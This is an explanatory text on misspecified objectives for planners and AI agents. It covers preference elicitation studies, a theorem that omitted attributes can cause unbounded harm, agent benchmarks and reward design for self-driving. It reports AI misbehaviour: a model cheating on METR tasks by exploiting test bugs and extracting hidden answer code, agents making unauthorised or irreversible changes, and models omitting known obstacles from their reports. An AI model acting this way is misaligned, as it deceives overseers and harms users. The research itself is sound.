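Only three of the seven plans can have the best total. Plan 4 is slower and more expensive than Plan 3, and Plan 6 is slower and more expensive than Plan 5. No plan is both faster and cheaper than Plan 2 or Plan 5, but for every weight some other plan has a better total than either.

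Nguyen and colleagues judge a list of plans by the score a person would get by choosing the best plan on it, averaged over all possible weights. If every weight is equally likely, offering only Plan 7 gives an average of 8.5, where lower is better. Offering Plans 1 and 7 improves this to 7.36, and adding Plan 3 improves it only to 7.32. So the two extremes, Plans 1 and 7, are the best choice for a list of two.

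This result depends on people trading time against cost at a constant rate. Someone who must finish within ten units of time and otherwise wants to save money would choose Plan 5, which costs 12. The best option for that person on the list of three is Plan 3, which costs 15. A designer who isn't sure that the rate is constant should therefore also show plans that no other plan beats on every attribute.

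In the other version of the problem, the planner doesn't even know which attributes matter. Nguyen and colleagues then look for plans that differ as much as possible in their actions, in the states they pass through or in how each action makes later ones possible. For actions, the distance between two plans is the share of all the actions in either plan that they don't have in common:

$$\delta(p, p') = 1 - \frac{|A(p) \cap A(p')|}{|A(p) \cup A(p')|}$$

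Two plans with three actions each, two of them shared, are at a distance of $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$.

The reasoning is that different plans are less likely to be equally good. Suppose that two out of five plans are best, two are in the middle and one is worst. A random pair from the same level has a 1/2 chance of including a best plan, while a random pair from different levels has a 3/4 chance. But people may not care about a difference in actions. Using another truck and driver could change every action in a delivery plan without changing what reaches the clinic or when. If the designer knows even a few attributes that matter, it is safer to compare plans on those.

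### Showing plans to a simulated user

*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents learn more by asking people about their preferences or by showing them plans. Each agent is a language model that can use tools. It starts with a request that lists conditions, such as restaurants rated at least 3.8, and may revise these conditions before a separate planner searches for a plan that meets them.

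The agent learns from a simulated user with six hidden preferences. A formula calculates each possible plan's utility from these preferences and a penalty for overspending. The user accepts a plan if it meets one mandatory condition and its utility is at most 0.05 below that of the best plan the original request allowed. A language model puts the user's reactions into words without revealing any numbers. The agent can ask questions or show plans a total of 10 times.

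A list of strict conditions can't express most trade-offs, so Zhang and colleagues allow conditions of the form

$$c_i \vee (c_i^- \wedge c_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the original condition, $c_i^-$ is a weaker version of it, and $c_j$ is a condition on another attribute that makes up for the loss. For example, restaurants must have an average rating of at least 3.8, or at least 3.3 if meals average under $30. A rating of 3.4 is thus an intermediate outcome that is acceptable at one price and not at another.

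The study used 88 travel problems and 87 shopping problems built from existing benchmarks. In each problem, the original request excludes a trade-off that the user would accept, and a reference version of the conditions adds it. In travel, the planner found an acceptable plan in 12 per cent of cases with the original requests and 55 per cent with the reference version. With no conditions at all, the figure was 8 per cent, because the planner had little to guide it towards the few acceptable plans. In shopping, the reference version raised the figure from 26 to 38 per cent with one planner and from 22 to 57 per cent with another.

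The agents recovered only some of the acceptable plans that the requests had excluded. Across 14 combinations of model and software in the travel problems, the revised conditions admitted at most 32 per cent of the acceptable plans, compared with 54 per cent for the reference version. Across eight combinations in shopping, they admitted at most 13 per cent, compared with 53 per cent. These percentages give more weight to plans the user clearly likes than to borderline ones. In the travel problems, about three quarters of the agents' actions were asking questions or checking plans without consulting the user, and only a tenth were showing the user a plan.

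Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash follow four fixed procedures on the travel problems, to separate the effect of the method from that of the model. *Recall* is the share of acceptable plans that the revised conditions allow, and *precision* is the share of allowed plans that are acceptable. Each problem gets a score that combines the two, and the overall score is the average of these.

| Procedure | Recall | Precision | Overall score | Planner's plan accepted |
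|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about preferences | 9.6 | 14.7 | 5.3 | 22% |
| Revise without consulting the user | 22.9 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 19% |
| Show one excluded plan at a time | 43.6 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 35% |
| Show pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 28.6 | 14.6 | 12.3 | 26% |
| Reference version | 53.8 | 26.5 | 21.5 | 55% |

Showing single plans scored 9.7 points higher than asking (95 per cent confidence interval: 5 to 15 points). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 11.2 points. Most of the benefit came early. After about four units of feedback, the conditions continued to admit a growing number of acceptable plans, but the planner's rate of finding one stopped improving.

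One of the travel problems shows how asking questions could fail. The user wanted a three-day trip from Newark to Savannah for $1,400, with restaurants that served at most two cuisines on average. The agent didn't know that this user cared much more about cheap meals than about the number of cuisines. Of about 7.4 million possible plans, nearly 52,000 were acceptable, but the request allowed only 20 plans, seven of them acceptable. The agent that asked questions used all ten of its questions without changing the limits in the request. The agent that showed the user single plans gradually relaxed the limits on cuisines and cost until they allowed 47,420 plans, of which 41 per cent were acceptable.

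The comparison put questions at a disadvantage, however, because the asking agent could ask only about one attribute at a time, and only which direction the user preferred or whether the attribute mattered. It couldn't ask how many extra cuisines the user would accept for cheaper meals, or offer a standard gamble. The experiment is therefore good evidence that showing plans works better than asking simple questions about single attributes, but it didn't test showing plans against well-chosen questions about trade-offs.

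A better overall score also did not always lead to a better plan. With conditions from Gemini 3.6 Flash, the planner produced an accepted plan in 35 per cent of cases when the model showed single plans, and in 31 to 36 per cent when it worked freely in ordinary agent software. The conditions obtained by showing plans allowed more acceptable plans, but also many that the user would reject, and the planner sometimes chose those. When the model showed pairs of plans, it ended with a meaningful trade-off in only 28 of the 88 problems. In those 28 its precision was 20.4, compared with 15.1 for showing single plans, so the main difficulty seems to be finding the right trade-off.

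Zhang and colleagues checked the simulated user against 20 students. Each student read descriptions of six travellers and chose the plan that each traveller would prefer. In half the cases, the plan that didn't meet the request offered a trade-off that suited the traveller. In the other half, it compensated with something the traveller didn't care about. Most students agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other. Individual choices matched the simulated user's 76 per cent of the time. No fixed set of answers could have scored higher, because the students disagreed with one another.

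This supports the simulation's basic trade-offs, but the students were choosing for someone else from a written profile, and the researchers had picked six trips whose trade-offs were easy to describe. The study shows that people's judgments from such profiles are close to the formula's results, but not that people planning their own trips would accept the same plans or react as consistently over ten rounds.

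The simulated user also has fixed preferences and judges every plan exactly. Real people often form their preferences while looking at options, which is the paper's reason for showing them plans. An experiment with fixed preferences can't measure whether seeing plans helps them do so, or whether the first few plans shown bias their preferences toward those plans. Each problem also contains only one planted trade-off, whereas a real trip may involve several that interact.

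### Learning from rejected plans

Showing people plans helps only if the planner can use their reactions. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit. Each task has hidden constraints, some about the world, such as the house having no iron, and some about the user, such as an aversion to tools that produce a lot of heat. The model is told about a constraint only when it proposes a plan that violates it, and must then revise the plan.

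At the middle level of difficulty, with about 20 constraints of each kind per task, GPT-5 did best of the ten language models tested, succeeding in 67.75 per cent of tasks, though newer models may do better. A plan counted as a success if it met every constraint and other language models rated it feasible, physically plausible, effective and safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final plan met the constraints in 91 per cent of tasks, but it succeeded in only 35 per cent because many of those plans failed the other criteria. Tasks with only user constraints were harder than tasks with only world constraints. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a single preference can rule out many tools at once.

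Forgetting explains only part of the difficulty. When the researchers repeated all the known constraints to the model at every turn, accuracy rose by less than 3 per cent for three of the four models they tried. Telling models what was wrong with a failed plan improved accuracy by around 10 per cent, but it also made them break constraints they had previously met. A planner that learns from reactions therefore has to fix the latest complaint and recheck the whole plan against everything the person has said.

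Across the ten models, those that uncovered more constraints per turn were also more successful, with correlations of about 0.9. They may have explored a wider variety of plans, but a correlation among so few models doesn't show that exploring caused the success.

AdaPlanBench treats each of the user's preferences as a hard constraint. Someone who dislikes using hot tools might still accept an iron if it were the only way to have a suit ready for a wedding, but the benchmark would count that plan as a failure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are often softer and vaguer. A planner that treated every complaint as a permanent ban would do well on this part of the test, but it would soon rule out compromises the person would gladly accept.

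## What a planner does with what the ranking leaves out

The ranking will leave out some of what matters, however many questions the designer asks. The planner still has to pick a plan, and the harm it can do depends on the kind of gap.

If the ranking leaves out an attribute, the planner will give up any amount of it for any gain in an attribute that counts. In the clinic's penalty formula, each litre of fuel adds 0.1 to the penalty, and nothing else about the route counts. If driving across a neighbour's vegetable garden saves half a litre, the planner will flatten the vegetables to reduce the penalty by 0.05. It would do the same to save a spoonful of fuel.

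If nobody has compared two outcomes, the planner falls back on whatever rule its programmer chose, such as keeping the first plan it found. The choice is arbitrary but can still be systematic. A search that tries short plans first will favor short plans every time, and the designer may mistake this for something the clinic asked for.

The designer may also give an intermediate outcome the wrong value. Suppose late linen is really worth 0.85, but the designer wrote 0.98. The planner picks Plan B, which scores 0.98, over Plan C, which scores 0.97, and the clinic gets 0.12 less than Plan C would have given it.

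A wrong value does limited harm if the error is limited. Write $U$ for a plan's true expected utility and $\hat U$ for the one the planner calculates. If every outcome's stated value is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, and the planner chooses $P$ when the best plan is $P^*$, then

$$U(P) \;\ge\; \hat U(P) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat U(P^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; U(P^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because the planner preferred $P$. The chosen plan is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. If an attribute is missing, the error can be as large as that attribute's full importance, and the guarantee is then very weak.

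### Over-insuring a goal

A plain success-or-failure goal doesn't count what is lost in achieving it, so the planner will accept any loss to raise its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999.

Suppose each robot has a 0.9 chance of getting the medicine to the clinic by noon, independently of the others.

| Robots sent | Chance that at least one arrives | Gain from the last robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
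| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |

If the objective contains only the goal, the planner sends every robot it has. Suppose instead that a successful delivery is worth as much as 1,000 litres of fuel and each trip uses 20 litres. The second robot adds the equivalent of 90 litres and the third only 9, so the planner sends two. But it will still use anything the objective doesn't count if that makes success more likely. For example, it will close the road to other traffic all morning to raise the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.991.

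The problem can continue after the delivery. If the robot's camera is wrong once in a thousand times, each additional look makes success a little more certain. A planner that values only the probability of success always has some reason to check again, because no observation makes that probability exactly 1.

### When the harm has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when omitting an attribute can do unlimited harm. To illustrate, suppose a clinic divides ten hours of robot time between deliveries, $x$, and cleaning, $y$, so that $x + y = 10$. The true utility is $\ln x + \ln y$, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before, and utility falls without limit as either approaches zero. The planner's ranking counts only deliveries.

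| Deliveries | Cleaning | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The planner keeps moving time from cleaning to deliveries, and true utility falls without limit as cleaning time approaches zero. If the clinic starts with one hour of deliveries and nine of cleaning, the early moves raise true utility, so a designer who watched only the first four hours being moved would conclude that the ranking worked.

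The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The person cares about several attributes, and more of any of them is always better.
- The planner's score covers only some of these attributes and always rises with each of them.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- Each attribute has a floor, a level below which it can't fall.
- The planner optimises fully, so it eventually reaches the highest possible score or raises its score without limit.

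If the planner settles in a final state, every attribute the ranking omits is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the planner could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the ranking includes, and raise its score, so it would not have settled.

That is not always a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. To show when it is one, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell pick any level of true utility $u$, however low, and argue as follows.

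1. Take all the affordable states whose true utility is at least $u$. Assume that this set is *compact*, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction.
2. A continuous score always has a highest value on a compact set. Call the state with the highest score $s^*$.
3. Starting from $s^*$, take a little from an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to increase a counted one. If the omitted attribute's floor is low enough, this is possible, and the new state has a higher score than $s^*$.
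4. The new state's true utility must be below $u$, because $s^*$ had the highest score of all the states at or above $u$.
5. A planner that optimises fully will go on to scores higher than that of $s^*$, and every state with such a score has a true utility below $u$.

Since $u$ can be any number, utility can fall below any given level if the floor is low enough. This is true whichever attributes the designer left out and however the planner searches.

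Compactness is also necessary for this guarantee of harm. If the set stretches to infinity for some $u$, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete score that a planner could maximise while true utility keeps returning to $u$ or above. For example, if the true utility were $x + y$, the planner could exchange cleaning for deliveries forever and the clinic would lose nothing. Diminishing returns make the difference. Roughly, harm is guaranteed if utilities and resource use both add up across attributes, and each attribute's extra value per unit of resources falls towards zero as its level rises. The last hour added to deliveries is then worth less than the hour taken from cleaning. (The logarithm has no value at or below zero, while the theorem needs a utility for every amount, so the ten-hour example illustrates the theorem without being an exact case of it.)

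The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four amounts, and the squares of the amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16, and its score counts only revenue and engagement. As it raises its score, it may pass through a state with all four at 5, for a total of 20. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in true utility whichever two attributes the score counted. The loss is only moderate when the amounts cannot go below zero.

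### How closely real tasks fit

Resources are almost always limited, since most tasks compete for time, money or somebody's attention. But an attribute left out of the ranking is at risk only if the planner can gain something by sacrificing it. The planner gains nothing by changing the colour of the packaging if no colour is cheaper, but it can take a shortcut through the vegetable garden.

The assumption that more is always better often fails. Once the warehouse has its 100 tons of tomatoes, further deliveries score nothing, so the planner has no reason to use up anything else to provide them. A goal that a plan only has to meet once should be safer still. Over-insurance weakens this protection, because the planner can nearly always make meeting the goal a little more likely.

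No real planner optimises fully. A planner with ten minutes to search and one robot to command will miss many ways of exploiting a gap in the ranking. But it doesn't need to find all of them, and a better planner will find more. A ranking that worked well for years with a weak planner may therefore fail with a strong one, even though the ranking hasn't changed.

The floor determines how large the loss can be. If a robot flattens a garden, the loss is at most what the garden was worth. A hard constraint can also act as a floor. If the designer requires at least one hour of cleaning, the planner stops at (9, 1), where utility is 2.20. But designers can only constrain attributes they have thought of, and those could have been in the ranking from the start.

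Unlimited harm is thus an extreme case, and few everyday tasks meet its conditions. The first result applies much more widely. A planner will tend to use up an omitted attribute whenever it can gain anything by doing so.

### Language-model agents with incomplete instructions

When a language model acts through tools such as email or a command line, the instruction it receives takes the place of the ranking, and people usually leave a great deal out of instructions.

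In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they do. The team wrote 48 computer tasks in seven versions each, one complete and six with something vague or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows five of the versions.

| Instruction | Task completed | Constraints obeyed | Both |
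|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background information missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal mostly stops the work, and the user notices. Without the constraints, the agents finish as often as before but break the rules in nearly every run, so someone who checks only the finished work sees nothing wrong.

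Huang and colleagues scored the runs against rules that the agents had never seen and supplied tools that broke those rules, so the 4.7 per cent doesn't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. The 98.7 per cent is just as important, because it shows that agents nearly always obeyed the constraints they knew about. This gives designers a strong reason to write constraints down.

Agents also have to act when the instruction doesn't single out one object. An instruction to delete "the old branch" of a software project may fit several branches, and nothing ranks deleting one above deleting another. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 such maintenance tasks in 32 wordings each. When the wording named a unique target, agents did what the user intended and nothing more in 67.9 per cent of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest wording,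 they did so in 8.6 per cent of such runs and changed a wrong object in 75.1 per cent.

The potential damage from a mistake hardly affected whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0 per cent when it would spread irreversibly to shared systems. If the agents had given weight to that damage, they should have guessed less often when it was large.

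In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents changed a wrong object or went further than necessary in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs, depending on the model and harness. The abstract gives 55.8 to 67.8 per cent, which is a percentage of only the runs in which the agent acted. The researchers used mostly small models and switched off the confirmation step that many users keep, so a careful user of a current model should expect fewer violations.

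*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) looks at unwanted side effects in 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of permitted changes, and any other change counts as unauthorised. For example, an agent that has to answer a customer's email might also add a comment to the company's internal ticket. Across 11 models, 15.2 per cent of runs included an unauthorised change. The rate was 38.8 per cent for ambiguous requests, although the agents were told to ask about these.

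The paper also reports unauthorised changes in 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the goal. This overstates the problem, because the ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions and automatically count as meeting the goal. Without them, the figure is 4.1 per cent. Models with similar success rates can differ widely in how often they make unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 88.1 and 87.6 per cent of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes about three times as often, at 23.9 per cent against 7.5 per cent.

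### What a success by cheating is worth

Evaluators can leave gaps in a ranking too. In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*. This is the time skilled people need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

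A run like this is an intermediate outcome. The model produced the right answer, but not by solving the task. METR tried three ways of counting such runs:

| Cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No result | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. A model that cheated on a task might have managed it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Discarding the runs left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

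The right value depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator measuring ability should score a cheating run as the probability that the model would have solved the task honestly, which can be estimated by closing the loophole and running the task again. An evaluator deciding whether the model can work unsupervised may have to rank cheating below honest failure, because a user can see that a task has failed but may not notice a false success. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the instructions may account for some of the gap.

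### Whether capable models fill the gaps

One reply to these worries is that a capable language model has learned from an enormous amount of text what people usually want, so it doesn't treat everything unmentioned as worthless. If someone asks it to send medicine to a clinic, it will probably plan a route around the vegetable garden.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models inferred unstated requirements in 41.1 per cent of cases, but that prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. Writing down every requirement didn't reliably help either, because models can follow only a limited number of instructions at once and some requirements conflict.

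*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements that a model could discover by exploring the phone. In one task, the user wants to connect a colleague's earphones so that they can both listen to a podcast, with one earbud each. The model should also centre the balance and switch to mono sound, because each person would otherwise hear only one channel. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the model then has to restart it. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of tasks, and on average it met 72.7 per cent of a task's requirements.

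These numbers probably understate what models can do in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any task that every model in their trials passed, and the models couldn't ask the user anything. Newer models may also do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and the test covers only one kind of gap.

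Other recent evidence is less encouraging. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, two later models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A user may then mistake a partial success for a full one and never learn that the instruction had a gap.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Deciding what an instruction leaves out also takes judgement, so good results on coding tasks are weak evidence that a model will do it well.

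Models seem most reliable when common knowledge covers what the ranking leaves out. Almost anyone would know not to drive through a garden. But if a clinic has promised one supplier that its vans will never use the rear entrance, general knowledge won't reveal that, so the model has to find the rule in the clinic's records or somebody has to provide it.

### Asking when unsure

Instead of treating a missing value as zero, a planner can treat it as unknown and ask. Suppose that crossing the garden saves time worth 5. The planner gives a probability $p$ that somebody cares about the vegetables, in which case the damage costs 50. Asking costs 1 and settles the matter. The planner's options are worth

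$$\text{cross: } 5 - 50p \qquad \text{ask: } 5(1-p) - 1 = 4 - 5p \qquad \text{go round: } 0$$

Asking is best when $p$ is between about 0.02 and 0.8. A planner that is nearly sure the garden doesn't matter drives across it, and one that is nearly sure it matters goes around. If $p$ is exactly 0, the planner never asks, however much damage driving across might do.

A planner will ask about the garden only if it already suspects that the garden matters. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more as the possible damage grew. An agent that sees three old branches can ask which one the user means, but nothing prompts it to ask about a rule that nobody has mentioned.

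Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped. Wherever an agent had asked a question, they replaced its result with the average for the same task with complete instructions. This raised the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the constraints were missing. These estimates may be too high, because they assume that one question gets the agent everything it needs to know.

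Asking questions also has drawbacks. In a test on 115 of the tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, asking for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent for three models, but the share of goals met fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. People may also stop reading the questions. Ji and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but someone who approves requests that often is likely to miss one that should be refused.

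The person can also revise the ranking unprompted as the work proceeds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work even if the ranking never covers everything. At each stage, the person gives the planner the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. With ten hours of robot time and a start at (1, 9), that means counting deliveries until the clinic reaches (5, 5), then stopping.

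The proof requires the planner to move slowly compared with the person's reactions. If it gets to (9.5, 0.5) before anyone looks, utility is 1.56, lower than at the start. The planner must also not waste resources, since a planner that could sacrifice a lot of cleaning for a tiny gain in deliveries would be too dangerous to switch on. And it must not interfere with the person's attempts to change its objective.

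### Penalties for side effects

Another remedy is to discourage the planner from changing anything it has no reason to change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that omitting attributes does no harm if they stay exactly as they were and the designer values the counted attributes correctly for those levels. Every gain in the planner's score is then a real gain. But the planner has to know about an attribute to hold it constant, and the original problem was that nobody had listed it.

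A designer can try to avoid the list by penalising change in general. The planner then maximises its score minus $\lambda$ times the amount of change, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a careful delivery scores 9 and causes 4 units of change, while a careless one scores 10 and causes 12. The careful delivery beats the careless one if $\lambda$ is above 0.125 and beats doing nothing if $\lambda$ is below 2.25, so any weight between the two works. But suppose the next task is to vaccinate a whole village, which also scores 9 and causes 100 units of change. Vaccinating beats doing nothing only if $\lambda$ is below 0.09, so no single weight suits both tasks.

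The designer also has to decide what counts as change. If the planner compares the world with how it was at the start, it may stop the neighbour from harvesting the vegetables, because that changes the garden. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare the world with what it would have been like if the AI had never existed. The harvest then doesn't count as a change, because it would have happened anyway. But a patient's recovery does count if it happened because the robot brought the medicine, so the designer has to exempt the effects that the delivery is for. Someone also has to decide how much a flattened garden counts compared with a tyre mark on the road, which is again a question about values.

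*Task Success Is Not Enough* takes a more practical approach, in which the designer lists what the agent may change and everything else is off limits, including things nobody has thought of. This works well for office software, where the system records every change, but less well for a robot, because nobody can list all the physical effects of a drive to the clinic. Such a list also forbids some changes that people would welcome. When three people reviewed a sample of the actions, a majority reached a clear verdict in 78 cases, and that verdict matched the list in 72 of them. In some other cases there was no majority. If only changes visible outside the organisation count as violations, the share of runs with a violation falls from 15.2 to 7.6 per cent.

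### Limits on optimisation

The theorem assumes that the planner optimises fully, so a designer can also tell the planner to stop early. If the clinic starts at (1, 9) and the planner stops at seven hours of deliveries, true utility rises from 2.20 to 3.04. But if the clinic starts at (5, 5), the same limit lowers true utility from 3.22 to 3.04. To set the limit well, the designer has to know roughly what the missing attribute is worth.

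Alternatively, the designer can restrict the planner to familiar plans, such as routes that human drivers have used. This would keep the robot out of the garden even if nobody mentioned it, because drivers don't cross gardens. But the planner would then miss any good route that no driver has tried, and it would copy the drivers' bad habits. The restriction also helps little with new kinds of tasks, where a designer is most likely to have forgotten something.

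The natural way to limit over-insurance is to specify what chance of success is enough. If 0.99 is enough, two robots will do, but sending ten robots or closing the road also meets that standard, so the planner may still do either. The designer can rule out the extra robots by asking for the plan that reaches 0.99 with the least fuel. The planner will then drive through the garden if that is the shortest route with a 0.99 chance of success.

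## Checking a ranking before the planner acts on it

A designer can find many of these faults while the robot is still in the depot, by testing the ranking in five steps:

1. Write out a handful of outcomes, most of them intermediate, and have people who know the task rank them without seeing the numbers.
2. Score the same outcomes with the objective and compare the two orders.
3. Work out the trade-offs that the numbers imply, in units that people understand.
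4. Run the planner in simulation and look through its best plans for anything objectionable.
5. Vary the weights that nobody is sure of and see whether the choice of plan changes.

Take the clinic's penalty formula, with its 80 for late medicine, 5 for late linen, another 15 for linen after 1 p.m. and 0.1 for each litre of fuel. Suppose that each trip uses 20 litres and that the staff rank five outcomes from best to worst like this:

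| Outcome, in the staff's order | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Both on time | 2 |
| Medicine on time, linen at 12:30 | 7 |
| Medicine on time, no linen | 22 |
| Medicine at 12:10, no linen | 102 |
| Robot stays at the depot | 100 |

The formula ranks the last two outcomes in the wrong order. Both break all three preferences, but delivering the medicine late also uses fuel, so it scores lower than not delivering it at all. On a day when there is no linen to send and a closed road makes delivery by noon impossible, the planner will leave the medicine at the depot. The earlier examples did not show this fault because in each one the medicine arrived on time or not at all.

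### Crash, stay parked or arrive

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of test to research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. They usually needed help from the papers' authors, because only one of the ten described its reward function and the rest of the task in full.

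"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares three trajectories: a car that drives to its destination, a car that drives just as well until it crashes halfway there, and a car that stays parked. Staying parked is the intermediate outcome because the car fails to take its passengers anywhere, but nobody gets hurt. Since a car can always stay parked, the value of doing so determines the crash risk above which it shouldn't drive at all.

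In one of the ten tasks, a crash was impossible. Of the reward functions for the other nine, only two ranked the three trajectories correctly. The other seven gave more reward for a drive that was certain to end in a crash than for staying parked. The table shows the two that passed and two of the seven that failed.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
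| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving around a town | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper prints −516, but its formula gives −2,342, and only that figure fits the rest of the calculation.)

The roundabout reward adds points for the car's speed ten times a second and subtracts 10 for a crash. By the time the car crashes, it has accumulated more than 600 points. The penalty would have to be above 661 just to make crashing score worse than staying parked.

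Knox and colleagues had to estimate some routes and speeds, and they added up the rewards without discounting. They expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions, which seems likely with gaps this large. But one of the seven failures came from a racing game, where road safety doesn't apply.

All nine reward functions rank arriving above the other two trajectories, so a test that only compared success with failure would have passed them all. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) uses such a test to screen reward functions before training, accepting those that score successful trajectories higher than unsuccessful ones. The test can catch gross errors with little computation, but it can't show whether a reward function distinguishes a harmless failure from a dangerous one.

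### How much risk the numbers accept

A correct ranking doesn't determine how much risk of a crash the car should take. A designer can find out by running the standard gamble in reverse, calculating the probability from the numbers assigned to the outcomes instead of asking a person for it.

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with returns of −10 for crashing, −5 for staying parked and 10 for arriving. If $p$ is the chance of arriving, the objective is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

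$$-5 = 10p - 10(1-p)$$

which gives $p = 0.25$. The objective therefore prefers driving to staying parked at anything better than one success to three crashes. Few passengers would accept that, although the three outcomes are in the right order.

To make the number easier to judge, they convert it to kilometres per crash. At the indifference point there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in a crash covers half the route. If the route has length $L$, the distance per crash is

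$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) L$$

With a route of 1 km, the example gives $1/3 + 1/2$, or about 0.83 km per crash.

For the two reward functions that ranked the trajectories correctly, the results are 1.02 km per crash in the crowd and 0.11 km at the intersection. Knox and colleagues compared these with estimates of how far American drivers travel per police-reported crash. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still be acceptable. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and many minor crashes are never reported to the police, but neither problem could explain so large a gap.

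The papers date from 2017 to 2020. They show how researchers wrote rewards at that time and aren't evidence about the cars on the road today.

The same calculation shows how large the crash penalty would have to be. Multiplying the strictest reward function's 1.02 km by 2,000 gives roughly 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenager. The intersection route is 20 metres long, so to match that rate, the objective must be indifferent between crossing and staying parked at about 100,000 successful crossings per crash. Arriving is worth 1.8 more than staying parked, so the crash penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

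One objection is that a beginner facing such a penalty would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this could happen and suggest starting with a driver that is already fairly good, or with a low penalty that is raised to its true value as the driving improves. In either case, the designer should write down the true penalty separately, so that a temporary aid to learning isn't used to judge the finished car.

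A designer can also include risky options in the list that people rank. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with returns of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so this reward function ranks it above staying parked. If people would refuse to ride in that car, their refusal reveals a fault in the reward function that ranking only the three certain outcomes would miss.

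### Counting the disagreements

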